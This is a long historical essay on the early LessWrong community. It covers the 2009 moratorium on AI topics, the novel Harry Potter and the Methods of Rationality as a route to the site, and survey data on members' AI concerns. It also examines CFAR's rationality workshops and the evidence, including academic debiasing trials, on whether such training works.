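Eleven days after "Value Is Fragile", Yudkowsky announced in *And say no more of it* (2009) that LessWrong would open with a two-month moratorium on Friendly AI, the Singularity and related subjects. It lasted until the end of April, according to LessWrong's *Topic that must not be named*. Members called the subjects "The Topics that Must Not be Named", after the villain in the Harry Potter books, and called the Singularity Institute "The Institute that Must Not be Named".

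Yudkowsky admitted that he had been writing too much about AI because the ideas had been building up in his head for years, and he apologised to readers who had no interest in it. He also wanted the new site to attract a general audience. But he was more concerned that some topics "tend to drive people crazy, even if there's truth behind them", and he listed quantum mechanics, Gödel's theorem, consciousness and AI.

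Yudkowsky thought that Friendly AI took the appeal out of ordinary work. He had seen people lose interest in tasks such as handing out leaflets about clear thinking, because these seemed trivial beside the prospect of building the AI itself. Yet the belief that leaflets might eventually help a Friendly AI project ought to have made people keener, since it gave them an extra reason to hand them out.

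Research also gave outsiders very little to do. He compared them to a lawyer who volunteers for an hour in a soup kitchen. The lawyer could pay for five workers by spending that hour at the office and donating the fee, but serving the soup keeps him involved, and he is more likely to give a substantial sum later. A campaign for rationality could offer outsiders plenty of tasks, such as getting schools to teach about biases, starting a magazine or handing out "Twelve Virtues of Rationality" on campus.

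Yudkowsky was open about wanting recruits. He gave one of his simpler motives as "First, produce rationalists", after which he would try to recruit some of them. He thought this could only work if he taught rationality for its own sake. After the ban, AI could return as one cause among several, and members would vote down anyone who steered every conversation towards their own cause. He also wrote that he had spent years trying to launch a movement around the Singularity directly and "it just wasn't getting traction". Muehlhauser said much the same in 2013. Neither gave figures, but Yudkowsky's account is better evidence because he wrote it at the time of the decision.

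One reader objected that nobody can fully serve two aims at once, so any move towards the hidden goal must detract from the open one. Yudkowsky replied that this holds for perfect reasoners, but that imperfect ones may do worse at a goal by pursuing it directly. Another reader, who had come two months earlier for the AI material, begged Yudkowsky to bring it back.

The ban applied only to new discussion. LessWrong opened with posts from Overcoming Bias, including the essays on AI, so a newcomer in March 2009 could read the whole argument but could not discuss it there until May.

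### *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*

In 2010 Yudkowsky began publishing the novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* online, chapter by chapter, under the pen name "Less Wrong". He finished it in 2015. The novel is fan fiction, a fan's story set in another author's world. In this version, Harry's aunt has married a professor, and Harry has read a great deal of science before he arrives at wizard school. He assumes that magic has rules and that he can find them by experiment.

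Yudkowsky builds some scenes around a single lesson. On the train to school, Harry tells Hermione that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a rule, and that she can test as many other triplets as she likes before guessing it. She tests only triplets that fit the rule she has in mind, hears "yes" each time, and guesses wrong. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order, which she could have found out by testing a triplet she expected to fail. The psychologist Peter Wason devised the task in 1960, and Yudkowsky had already used it in a 2007 essay. In the novel, readers can try to guess the rule before Harry reveals it.

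A longer episode resembles the institute's own plan. Draco Malfoy believes that wizards are growing weaker because they marry people without magic. Harry teaches him to list rival explanations and work out what each one predicts, rather than arguing with him. The evidence they gather suggests that magic depends on a single inherited trait, which such marriages can't dilute, and Draco is horrified to find that he no longer believes what his father taught him. Harry had hoped for this, much as Yudkowsky hoped that some of his readers would come to agree with him about AI. But Yudkowsky decided how his characters' experiments turned out, so although readers can learn from the story how it feels to follow evidence, they can't learn whether real evidence would lead to his view.

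The novel contains little about AI, so any readers who reached the institute's work did so through the website. Someone who enjoyed Harry's lessons could look up the pen name, find LessWrong, start on the Sequences and eventually reach the essays about AI. The article *Rationalist community* confirms that the story led people to LessWrong, and a survey of the site's users from late 2011 indicates roughly how many.

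In *2011 Survey Results*, 196 of the 1,090 respondents (18%) had found LessWrong through the story, a novel that was then less than two years old and unfinished. Leaving out the 302 people who had been reading since the Overcoming Bias days, the share is a quarter. Links on other blogs brought 259 people, friends brought 121, and search engines brought 96. The blog respondents named most often was Muehlhauser's Common Sense Atheism, with 18 people. Only one person came because of a class at school, although Yudkowsky had thought a university course would be a good way to teach this material.

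Fiction therefore helped reach many more people. The published results don't compare the views of people who came through the story with everyone else's, so they don't show whether those readers were more or less likely to come to worry about AI.

### What the surveys found about AI

The blogger Scott Alexander ran the early LessWrong surveys. The first, in 2009, had 166 respondents, and the 2011 survey had 1,090. *This LessWrong Survey had the lowest turnout since Scott’s original survey* lists 1,195 and 1,636 respondents for the next two. The 2011 survey is especially useful here because it asked respondents which catastrophe they feared most and how much of the Sequences they had read.

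| Most feared catastrophe in 2011 | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Bioengineered pandemic | 194 |
| Unfriendly AI | 180 |
| Nuclear war | 151 |
| Ecological collapse | 145 |
| Economic or political collapse | 134 |
| Natural pandemic | 89 |
| Asteroid | 46 |
| Nanotechnology | 46 |

AI came second, although the website's founder had spent a decade warning about it. About 420 respondents had read at least three-quarters of the Sequences. Even if all 180 people who named AI were among them, the essays could have persuaded at most about 43% of these readers to put AI first, and the other 57% chose something else or did not answer. One member thought the result looked bad for the institute. Another replied that if five respondents in six had named AI, people would have called it groupthink.

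The question is a strict test, though, because someone who put pandemics first and AI a close second might still be willing to give money or change careers. It also doesn't separate people who had read the argument and rejected it from those who had never reached it. Almost a third of respondents had at most glanced at the Sequences.

A commenter then checked whether the most committed members differed from the rest. The commenter gave each of 822 respondents a single score based on how much of the Sequences they had read, how long they had been in the community, and their karma, the points that members give one another for posts and comments. People who scored high were more likely to name unfriendly AI as the greatest danger. They also expected the Singularity sooner and thought humanity less likely to reach 2100 without a catastrophe. All these differences were statistically significant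 at the 1% level, but the commenter gave only their direction, not their size.

Yudkowsky would have hoped for this pattern, but a selection effect could also produce it among the site's own readers. Suppose that 1,000 people discover the site and 100 of them already worry about AI. Those 100 enjoy the essays more, and 60 of them read to the end, compared with 180 of the other 900. Of the 240 who finish, 25% worry about AI, compared with about 5% of the 760 who don't. The finishers are almost five times as likely to be worried, even though the essays persuaded nobody.

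In the same analysis, committed members also reported higher IQs, which hints that something like this was going on. Essays about bias are unlikely to have raised anybody's IQ by much, so it is more likely that a certain kind of person stayed, or that committed members exaggerated more. The use of karma is also a problem, because members may give more points to people they agree with. Anyone who shares the community's view of AI would then score higher on "commitment" for that reason alone.

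The surveys also did not track how individuals' views changed over time. People who had read the essays, disagreed and left were no longer there to answer, and those who remained could choose whether to take part. More than half of the respondents in 2012 had not taken the survey the year before, which also makes trends hard to interpret. For example, the results from 2009 and 2011 do not clearly show growing alarm. The average estimate of humanity's chance of reaching 2100 without a disaster that kills over 90% of people fell from 73% to 68%, but the median stayed at 80%. The median guess for the date of the Singularity moved later, from 2067 to 2080, and most respondents in 2011 were new. To find out whether the essays changed minds, Alexander would have had to ask newcomers about AI when they arrived and question the same people a year later, including those who had left.

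### Method and conclusion

Yudkowsky distinguished teaching people how to think from telling them what to think. In "Archimedes's Chronophone" (2007), he imagined a device for speaking to Archimedes that transmits the thinking behind a person's words instead of the words. If someone recommends giving women the vote because that is the respectable opinion today, Archimedes hears advice to find a wise tyrant, the respectable opinion in his time. By this standard, readers who worry about AI because Yudkowsky writes well have learned to trust a good writer but not how to think.

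The 2009 survey has some evidence on whether readers were picking up his conclusions. In *Survey Results*, Alexander reported that people who had been around for longer and had read more of the posts were more likely to believe in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality. They were also more likely to think that cryonics, the freezing of dead people for later revival, might work. Overcoming Bias had argued for both of these unusual views. Belief in God or aliens showed no similar link with reading, as one would expect if the essays passed on particular opinions. However, hardly anyone on the site believed in God, so there was little room for change. Alexander had also tested a couple of hundred correlations, and around ten of those would look significant by chance. In 2011 the link with many-worlds appeared again,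 but long-standing members were now less confident than others about cryonics, which suggests that readers did not accept everything they were told.

*Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life* (2015) argued that the Sequences neglect evidence, most of all in the essays on quantum physics and AI, where Yudkowsky drew firm conclusions from thought experiments alone. It also criticized talks by futurists and scientists, and argued that the philosophers among them made the most serious mistakes, mostly by relying on analogies. One example was the claim that people could no more predict a superintelligence than a chimpanzee could predict a person. The essay replied that chimpanzees can't do mathematics, whereas physicists reason successfully about eleven-dimensional space without being able to picture it.

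He contrasted this with the way scientists had dealt with asteroids. They didn't know which ones crossed the Earth's orbit, so they built telescopes. To learn what asteroids were made of, they sent probes and collected meteorites. He wanted people who worried about AI to likewise list what they didn't know, and then run experiments to find out.

One reader replied that the critic was himself using an analogy when he argued from asteroids to AI. The same reader had searched LessWrong for posts about reasoning by analogy and found four, three of which argued against it. This reader also thought some questions, such as those in mathematics and cryptography, suit theory better than experiment, and warned that researchers who insist on experiments may study whatever is easy to test instead of what matters. Another member agreed with much of the criticism but defended thought experiments as a way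 of deciding which ideas to test, since nobody can test everything and choosing one hypothesis over another already means judging it more promising. The critic answered that a thought experiment can show people that they are confused and should investigate, but it is not evidence. He wrote that Einstein had used thought experiments beautifully, but that it still took observations to prove Einstein right.

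Each side is right about part of the argument about AI. A thought experiment is enough to show that a mind without human values is possible, just as a mathematician can prove that something exists by giving one example. But the critic can reasonably demand tests of the claim that the machines people build will have such minds, because that is a question about engineering. The essays move from the first claim to the second with less evidence than readers should accept by the standards in the early chapters.

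In 2015 Yudkowsky published the essays as a book, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, and listed his mistakes in the preface. The biggest, he wrote, was not realising that the hard part of learning to think well is practice rather than theory. He had also chosen grand, abstract problems as examples when he could have helped people with their daily lives, and had written too much about belief and too little about action. He thought the material was badly organised, and he regretted being so rude about ideas he considered stupid. He did not count his conclusions about AI among the mistakes. By then, CFAR had spent about three years trying to teach the practical skills he felt the essays had neglected.

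## Camps and workshops, and whether the training worked

Yudkowsky's colleagues had been running classes for four years by the time he wrote that the hard part of thinking well is practice. In *Rationality Boot Camp* (2011), the Singularity Institute announced ten weeks of summer activities meant to teach mental skills. Students would do any necessary reading before they arrived.

### The camps of 2011

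Students in the programme would practise betting at the right odds and taking account of what other people know, and an instructor can check both against the facts. They would also practise mindfulness meditation and Rejection Therapy, in which a person makes requests that others are sure to refuse. The organisers hoped these exercises would teach focus and social courage, which help people act on their conclusions but don't make the conclusions more accurate. CFAR's later workshops also combined these two kinds of training.

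Many people couldn't spare ten weeks, so the institute added a one-week camp in Berkeley from 28 May to 4 June. The organisers said in a comment on the minicamp announcement that the building for the boot camp had come with a free week's rental. Salamon, Muehlhauser and Divia Melwani taught, and the institute paid for tuition, room and board. The announcement, *Mini-camp on Rationality, Awesomeness, and Existential Risk*, says the institute ran the camp because it needed "more rational, effective people" who could help reduce existential risk by training for the research, funding it or using their influence in other ways.

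The staff considered choosing students at random from the applicants, which would have let them later compare those admitted with those rejected, but they decided to admit the 25 people they most wanted. This favoured applicants who had already done something impressive, and the staff noticed that it worked against younger ones, who probably had more room to grow. If the staff chose well, those 25 would do better than the rejected applicants even if the camp taught them nothing. The staff recorded who had just missed a place, for a rough comparison.

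### Four and a half days in a shared house

EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality* lists Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch as CFAR's founders in 2012. In *New applied rationality workshops (April, May, and July)*, one of Salamon's colleagues recalls doubting that they could be ready for their first workshops in six weeks, but deferring to Salamon's greater experience. Some guests that May slept in a heap on the living-room floor, but the colleague still thought the organizers had learned more by starting than they would have by planning. Another minicamp ran from 21 to 28 July, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*.

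The workshops soon settled into a standard format. About 25 guests arrived at a large house on a Wednesday evening and left on Sunday night or Monday morning. They usually shared bedrooms, and spent the days in small classes with exercises in pairs and the evenings in conversation. *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* (2025), which announced CFAR's return after about five years of near-inactivity, says the workshops last this long because people need roughly two days to get used to a group of strangers, which leaves two and a half for serious conversation. From 2012 to 2020 CFAR held about sixty retreats of four days or more, and Salamon puts the number of guests at about 1,900 in *What's going on at CFAR?*.

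A workshop cost $3,900, including room and board, and participants who later decided it hadn't been worth the money could ask for a refund. The fees covered the workshops but not the whole organisation. When CFAR appealed for donations in *Why CFAR?* in December 2013, it paid five full-time staff $3,500 a month each before tax. It later received much larger sums. Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality General Support* describes a two-year grant of $1,035,000.

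Most of the classes taught one technique each. "Goal factoring" means listing everything a person wants from an activity and looking for easier ways to get each thing. The 2025 announcement applies it to the workshop itself, and suggests that readers who mainly want a break could go camping with friends. "Hamming questions", named after the mathematician Richard Hamming, are about what the most important problem in a person's life is and why they aren't working on it. Instructors also told guests who noticed an important problem to spend five minutes, timed with a clock, trying to solve it.

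### A trigger-action plan

A trigger-action plan is a decision to take a specific action when a specific event happens. Psychologists call it an implementation intention.

Suppose Marta means to phone her grandmother every week but keeps forgetting. Resolving to "call more often" doesn't settle when to call, so she looks for a weekly event that she can't miss and that leaves her free to call. She goes running on Sunday mornings, so she chooses the moment she puts her keys on the hook afterwards. The action should be small enough to do without thinking, so she plans to open her grandmother's number before she takes off her shoes.

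She then tests the plan with a technique CFAR calls the inner simulator. She imagines that three weeks have passed without a call, and notices that this doesn't surprise her at all. She asks herself what went wrong and realises that she leaves her phone in the bedroom when she runs. She decides to leave the phone under the key hook instead, and walks through the door several times to rehearse.

There is good evidence that such plans help. *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006) combined 94 tests and found an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations on whether people reached their goals. So CFAR was teaching at least one technique that psychologists had already tested thoroughly.

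Marta could use the same method on her thinking. She might decide that whenever she enjoys seeing an opponent's argument fail, she will name one thing the opponent could still be right about. But this trigger is a faint feeling that lasts a second or two, and she may not notice it. She knows by Monday if she has forgotten her grandmother, but nothing alerts her when she forgets to be fair to an opponent, so she may go on believing that the plan works.

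### Doubts from 2009 and 2010

Members of LessWrong had questioned the benefits of rationality training well before the first camp. In "3 Levels of Rationality Verification", published in March 2009, Yudkowsky worried that a school of rationality could end up like a martial-arts school whose students never fight anyone else, and he described three kinds of test. A reputational test is a realistic trial that keeps a school honest, even if nobody can score it precisely. An experimental test is accurate enough to show which of two teaching methods works better on average. An organisational test is so hard to cheat on that an employer could rely on it to judge an individual.

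The next month Scott Alexander published "Extreme Rationality: It's Not That Great". He accepted that ordinary good sense is useful but doubted that people gain much by adding a formal study of biases and probability, which he called "x-rationality". He felt that it had given him clarity of mind but very few practical benefits, and he saw no sign that successful people in history had studied anything like it. One of his explanations was that people often know what they should do and then don't do it, which better reasoning wouldn't fix. That April, Yudkowsky conceded part of the point when he told readers that he had developed his techniques for his own projects.

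In 2010 Patri Friedman made a harsher charge in "Self-Improvement or Shiny Distraction". He argued that people improve through effort and practice, and that a blog full of interesting posts makes its readers feel that they are improving while using up the time they need to do it. Salamon answered in "Goals for Which Less Wrong Does (and Doesn't) Help". She described a man she called Jim, who wanted to choose a career that would help humanity. Friedman's post had impressed him so much that he had blocked LessWrong on his computer. But when he explained his plans, Salamon noticed several mistakes in his reasoning that she thought the site could have helped him with, and she saw nothing else in his busy life that would correct them.

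Friedman may have been right about most readers and Salamon about Jim. Someone who wants to run every morning will learn quickly whether a method works and doesn't need a theory of evidence, but someone choosing a career for its effect on the next century could be wrong for decades without finding out. The institute cared most about people in Jim's position, for whom it is also hardest to show that training has worked.

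### The randomised camps of 2012

CFAR tried to test its training experimentally almost immediately. For its summer 2012 camps, it randomly assigned some of the applicants, admitting 15 and keeping 17 as a control group. Both groups filled in surveys before the camp and a year later, and their friends filled in surveys about them. Staff also interviewed people about intellectual topics before the camp and scored how well they reasoned. The scores proved unreliable and took a lot of work to produce, so CFAR did not repeat the interviews after the camp.

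A year later, the guests' income, happiness and exercise had not visibly improved. The guests scored higher on short measures of emotional stability and general self-efficacy, the belief that one can deal with whatever comes up. CFAR's research associate, Dan Keys, has warned against reading much into these results, because the group was small and the survey had many questions. With that many, a few are likely to show a difference by chance.

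The disappointing results are hard to interpret for the same reason. With about 16 people in each group, an effect must be about one standard deviation for a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and few courses change people that much in a year. One potential donor asked why CFAR had measured income and exercise if it didn't expect them to change. CFAR answered that it had asked about many things to find out which were worth testing properly later, and had expected most results to be negative.

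CFAR promised in 2013 to publish the details, but at the end of 2015 a member of the control group complained that they still hadn't appeared and said this made the newer data harder to trust. Keys agreed that holding the results back had been a mistake. He and his colleagues had thought such a small trial wasn't informative enough to write up.

### The 2015 study

CFAR's largest published study of its own workshops, Keys's *2015 Longitudinal Study*, has no control group, because Keys would have had to find people who wanted to attend and keep them away for a year. The study surveyed people about a week before their workshop and again about a year later. Everyone who attended a four-day workshop between February 2014 and April 2015 could take part. Of the 196 people who completed the first survey, 135 (69%) took the second. Their average age was 27.

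He reports each change as an effect size:

d = (average after − average before) / standard deviation before

If d is 0.3, a person who used to be exactly average would now score higher than 62% of the original group. The table gives some of his results.

| Measure | Effect size (d) | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Effective approaches to projects | 0.45 | yes |
| Emotions help more than they hinder | 0.41 | yes |
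| Satisfaction with work or studies | 0.36 | yes |
| Rate of finding useful new techniques | 0.34 | yes |
| Feeling less stuck in life | 0.31 | yes |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | yes |
| Happiness | 0.19 | yes |
| A reasoning puzzle | 0.19 | no |
| General self-efficacy | 0.16 | yes |
| Income | 0.05 | no |
| Useful conversations about one's own flaws and plans | 0.02 | no |
| Hours worked | −0.10 | no |

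Keys lists 24 measures, and participants had improved significantly on 13 of them. Chance alone would produce only one or two such results, so the participants' answers did change, though it's less clear why.

Some of the change may be in how participants describe themselves. The measure that improved most combines four statements about projects, and answers changed most on the one about anticipating obstacles. CFAR taught this directly, but Keys points out that participants also learned to admire it, so they might report doing it more often even if they didn't. He is similarly cautious about the result on emotions. Income and hours worked, which are less prone to this kind of wishful reporting, didn't change.

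People who got nothing from the workshop may also have ignored the second survey. If all 61 missing people had not changed, every effect would shrink to 69% of its reported size, and the largest would fall from 0.45 to 0.31. Keys doubted that the problem was this serious. He combined 12 of the measures into one score and found that the first tenth of people to reply had improved far more than everyone else, but among the rest, improvement hardly depended on how late they replied. For the last two workshops, he kept reminding people until 88% had replied, and their average improvement was the same as for the whole sample.

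Steady growth with age is a poor explanation for the participants' improvement. People in their twenties become more conscientious by only about 0.03 standard deviations a year, while the participants gained 0.24. Keys also found that participants who took the second survey after fifteen months or more had not improved more than those who took it after about six.

Regression to the mean is a more serious possibility. People may sign up for a workshop because their lives feel stuck, and a year later the bad patch would probably have passed with or without CFAR. Keys asked five colleagues to rate, from −10 to 10, whether participants tended to arrive at a low or a high point in their lives. The answers averaged 0.4, slightly toward the high end, but they were guesses by colleagues who hadn't met the participants until the workshop began. Keys also notes that many participants had signed up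 months ahead, so some bad patches would have ended before the first survey.

One reader suggested comparing attendees with people whom CFAR had accepted but who couldn't come because the dates clashed. This would have been a good way to control for regression to the mean, since both groups would have applied in the same state of mind. Keys answered that there were too few such people.

In the 2013 survey of LessWrong's members, people who had attended a CFAR workshop scored higher than other members on "growth mindset", the belief that one can change in important ways. This is probably because people with that belief are more likely to pay for a workshop, rather than because of the teaching. The guests in Keys's study scored 3.04 out of 4 on the same scale before their workshops, already higher than the 2.86 of the former guests in the LessWrong survey, and their scores had not changed significantly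 after a year.

Part of the difference in how often people found useful techniques also seems to have existed before the workshops. LessWrong members who had never attended one said they found a new technique every 154 days on average, while former guests said they found one every 81 days. But Keys's guests were already finding one every 98 days before they arrived, and one every 59 days afterwards. The workshop may well have helped, but comparing guests with other members would overstate CFAR's effect.

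CFAR kept collecting similar data. Dan Keys later explained that he analysed several workshops together because a single workshop had too few participants to distinguish a real change from noise.

### Whether the guests reasoned better

The significant improvements are almost all in instrumental rationality and well-being. Keys says that "epistemics" were not a focus of the study, although the institute's bet depended on them. He included questions on four reasoning errors. To prevent participants from remembering the answers, he gave each question to half of them before the workshop and to the other half afterwards. Each half was so small that he couldn't detect three of the errors even before the workshop, so he could hardly show that the workshop had reduced them.

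The fourth was a puzzle. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. Most people answer that there isn't enough information, because they don't know whether Anne is married.

Half the guests tried the puzzle before the workshop, and 34% solved it. The other half tried it afterwards, and 43% solved it. A real improvement of that size would be worthwhile, but Keys would have needed around 450 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it, and he had about 60. The guests were unusual even before the workshop. Only 14% of the people in an earlier academic study had solved the puzzle, while 46% of LessWrong members had in the site's 2012 survey.

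Guests who wrote about their experience were often enthusiastic, but less so about its effect on their reasoning. In *CFAR* (2013), Hoffman reported that he had begun to exercise every morning, for the first time since college, and had started to plan his career. He was disappointed that the workshop contained so little epistemic rationality. Salamon told him that CFAR had tried many ways of teaching it and found they didn't work. She also said that some ideas about belief become practical techniques when people use them. The inner simulator, for example, comes from the idea that people's beliefs should determine what they expect to happen.

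Hoffman wanted the missing part because he had caught his own mind contradicting itself. He had estimated the chance of a particular global catastrophe at about 2% in any one year, 5% in a decade and 6% in a century. If the yearly figure were right and stayed the same, the chance over ten years would be

1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18%

and over a century it would be about 87%. Arithmetic exposes the contradiction but can't say which of the three estimates to keep. He had a similar difficulty with arguments about AI. He found Yudkowsky convincing, then found Robin Hanson convincing, then Carl Shulman, and the three disagreed.

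Hoffman could bargain with CFAR because he was about to pledge money. CFAR promised that if donors gave enough to activate his pledge, it would run three more randomised experiments online and one in person on techniques of epistemic rationality. It also promised to take part in a forecasting tournament and to bring at least one new technique up to the standard of its full workshops. These experiments were sensible, but a donor had to ask for them almost two years after CFAR began.

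Looking back after a year, Ben Kuhn didn't think his reasoning had improved much, except that he had more time, energy and motivation for difficult thinking, which he conceded was important. In a 2013 comment on *Why CFAR?*, Shulman wrote that he saw no clear evidence yet that CFAR had made its participants more rational. He thought its workshops were valuable mainly because they paid for research into training that might work, and he wanted randomised trials that measured people's life outcomes or how well they predicted events.

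The training could also have made some people's reasoning worse. A commenter on the 2025 announcement had found the earlier workshops very helpful, but thought they had quite often damaged people's judgement because newcomers deferred to the group's view of what mattered. Keys's surveys couldn't have detected this, because a participant who had replaced his own opinions with his instructors' might well feel happier and less stuck.

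### What academic trials have found

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar, Baron and colleagues, 2014) describes the kind of trial that Shulman asked for. The psychologists randomly assigned some of their volunteer forecasters to take a short course in probability, which covered common biases and taught them to start with how often similar events had happened in the past. Those who took the course then predicted real political events more accurately than those who didn't.

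The researchers used the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the squared gap between a forecast and what happened. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance to an event that then occurs scores 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and lower is better. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen, Mellers and colleagues, 2016) looked at four years of the tournament and found that less than an hour of training had improved these scores by between 6% and 11%. In the example, a 10% improvement corresponds to saying 71.5% instead of 70%. That gain is small, but it was measured against actual events rather than reported by the forecasters themselves.

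*Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge et al., 2015) tested single-session training on six biases. Some people watched a video about the biases. Others played a computer game in which they searched for a missing neighbour, made judgements along the way and then learned how biased they had been. The game reduced bias by at least 32% immediately afterwards and by at least 24% two or more months later. The video reduced it by at least about 19% both times. Practice with personal feedback therefore did more than explanation alone, which supports CFAR's move from essays to classes. But the tests resembled the training, and people in an experiment on bias have good reason to watch for it.

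Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) dealt with that objection in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*. They trained 290 graduate students in three professional programmes. Depending on their timetables, students had the training either before or after they worked on a business case, and nobody told them that the two were connected. The case was modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, and it tempted students to look only at evidence for what they already believed. Students trained beforehand chose the biased solution less often. This is the best evidence here that a lesson about bias can improve a later decision even when nobody mentions bias at the time. However, the case was a classroom exercise with nothing at stake, and assignment by timetable was only roughly random.

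In 2009 Yudkowsky imagined an undergraduate course that would teach nearly all the basic skills of rationality. The closest test of that idea is *Critical Thinking Classes Can Debias Reasoning* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026), a field experiment with 397 participants. It compared undergraduate critical thinking classes with other classes in a philosophy department, and found that critical thinking classes can debias reasoning. Other philosophy classes make a good comparison because students who choose philosophy may already enjoy arguments more than most. Bishop, Feltz and Conway also point out that American colleges have taught critical thinking almost everywhere with little systematic evidence that it improves reasoning.

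These trials are good evidence that people can be taught to resist bias. But apart from the college classes, they tested short, narrow courses, most of them against a control group. CFAR, by contrast, taught many techniques in a few days and checked the results mostly by asking participants. The trials therefore can't show that CFAR's teaching worked, but they do suggest that CFAR could have tested a single class properly at a reasonable cost, using an online game or an hour's lesson instead of a whole retreat.

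### Why a skill learned in one place may not appear in another

Psychologists call it transfer when someone uses a skill on a different kind of task from the one they learned it on, and it happens much less often than teachers hope.

*Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980) showed that people who have read a story with a useful idea in it often don't think of using the idea until they get a hint. Participants read about a general who captures a fortress by splitting up his army and sending small groups along different roads. They then had to work out how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays when a ray strong enough to kill it would also kill the healthy tissue on the way. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. In one experiment, 92% of those who were told that the story might help solved the problem, compared with 20% of those who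 got no hint.

CFAR participants face the same difficulty at home. In class, a participant knows when to imagine how her plan might fail, but nobody reminds her to do it when she is about to accept a job. CFAR's instructors tried to reduce this difficulty by having participants practise on problems from their own lives, and trigger-action plans could supply some of the missing reminders. This may help explain why participants reported more progress with their projects than with anything else.

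Few debiasing studies have tested whether the training carries over to a different setting. A review by Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, found only 12 adequate studies that had retested people after two weeks or longer, and only one of these had tested for transfer.

The institute needed rationality skills to transfer to a very different subject. It hoped that people who had learned about evidence from coins, diseases and everyday plans would apply the same rules to machines that didn't exist yet. The Sequences don't show whether readers can do this, because Yudkowsky applied the rules to AI for them. A reader who avoids the conjunction fallacy when thinking about AI may only be remembering that he told her to. CFAR's guests had often read the Sequences too, so if one began to worry about AI after a workshop, that wouldn't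 prove the skills had transferred either.

### Salamon's explanation

CFAR stopped holding its regular workshops in 2020. Davis Kingsley, one of its staff, records four experimental workshops in Czechia in autumn 2022. That year Salamon tried to explain why CFAR hadn't got further towards what she called a "real/efficacious art of rationality".

According to Longterm Wiki's summary, Salamon thought the main obstacle was that imitating the teaching of rationality is easier and more rewarding from day to day than actually teaching it. She called the imitation "guessing the student's password", meaning that teachers learn what will please their students. The phrase adapts the title of Yudkowsky's essay "Guessing the Teacher's Password", about students who learn which words will please the teacher without understanding them. She thought self-help groups and the human potential movement had made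 the same mistake, and that teachers who keep making it gradually lose their own ability to think clearly.

Her explanation fits what happened at CFAR. An instructor can see the same day whether guests enjoyed a new class. Finding out whether it improved their judgement would take a control group, a reliable test and at least several months, and in 2012 CFAR had no reliable test. Most of the guests were clever, friendly people who had paid $3,900 and wanted to learn, so a class could be popular without being useful. If staff keep the classes that go well, the curriculum can drift towards what guests enjoy without anyone being dishonest.

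But CFAR might have struggled even if its staff had resisted this temptation. If reasoning skills rarely transfer, there may be no general art of rationality to discover, only separate skills such as forecasting, each with its own kind of practice. A lack of money may also have contributed. CFAR said in 2013 that it would run only small, cheap tests until somebody paid for larger ones. Salamon was in a good position to know what had gone wrong, though it would have been hard for her to judge it impartially. In 2025 she wrote that she still wasn't satisfied with what she had written about it.

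By then she was also looking for ways to give guests more contact with reality while they experimented on their own minds. She admired the people at Burning Man, a festival in the Nevada desert, who try out new identities while repairing complicated electronic sculptures without spare parts. If their new way of thinking doesn't work, the sculpture stays broken. She wrote that CFAR's workshops didn't provide enough of this contact, and asked readers for suggestions.

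## The objection that rationality work was a detour

In February 2011, more than a year before CFAR's first workshop, Holden Karnofsky asked the Singularity Institute's staff what proof of their good judgement they could show an outsider. People had asked GiveWell, his charity evaluator, for its views on the institute several times. In *Singularity Summit* (2010), a short GiveWell blog post from the previous June, he had written that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame many people laughed at the topic, but that he did not see the institute as a strong opportunity for donors.

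In the comments he added that most arguments for such charities would sound just as good if the facts about the world, the plan or the people were different. He had more trust in projects that were expected to produce visible results fairly soon, because the people running them could then use those results to correct their mistakes.

### The interview of 2011

Staff told Karnofsky that, besides research and academic papers, they were doing "evangelism", which meant interesting more people in the institute so that it could eventually form a research team. Yudkowsky's two books on rationality were meant to be a marketable version of the Sequences. The table uses the staff's rough figures and assumes that the fellows programme, which brought in visitors for a few months at a time, ran all year.

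| Item | Dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 80,000 |
| Vassar, president | 60,000 |
| Amy Willey, chief operating officer | 50,000 |
| Salamon | 36,000 |
| Fellows programme, at $15,000 a month | 180,000 |
| Everything else | 94,000 |
| **Total** | **500,000** |

The rationality books cost the institute Yudkowsky's salary, about a sixth of its budget. The fellows, who were trying to model friendliness and formalise a theory of decision-making, cost more than twice as much. But their programme was due to end in March, and the next one was the Rationality Boot Camp. If the camp cost as much per month as the fellows had, about half of the institute's spending that summer went on rationality.

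Money is a poor measure of the sacrifice, however, because Yudkowsky's time was the institute's scarcest resource. MIRI (2013) later wrote that he had done more than anyone to develop the technical side of Friendly AI theory. Suppose writing the Sequences took three years away from his research. A recruit half as productive would have to work for six years to make up the loss, and would count only if they wouldn't have come anyway. Two or three such recruits would have comfortably made up for the lost research, but a large audience would not have made up for any of it unless it produced researchers.

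Karnofsky told the staff that he agreed with many of their most controversial views, including that unfriendly AI could threaten humanity's existence, but he doubted that their work would help. Well-known people spoke at the institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, but few endorsed the institute's mission or its ability to carry it out. The staff named Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as endorsers. Tallinn had spent several days going around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for someone with a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas, found nobody, and become a donor.

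Karnofsky said a conversation with Tallinn might change his mind, but he also wanted to see achievements that many people had attempted and few had managed, such as patents, publications and products that sold. He thought people with rare insight and "general rationality" ought to be able to turn them into something others would recognise, though he didn't think Friendly AI required any of these achievements. Trying would also give the staff a check on their own intuitions.

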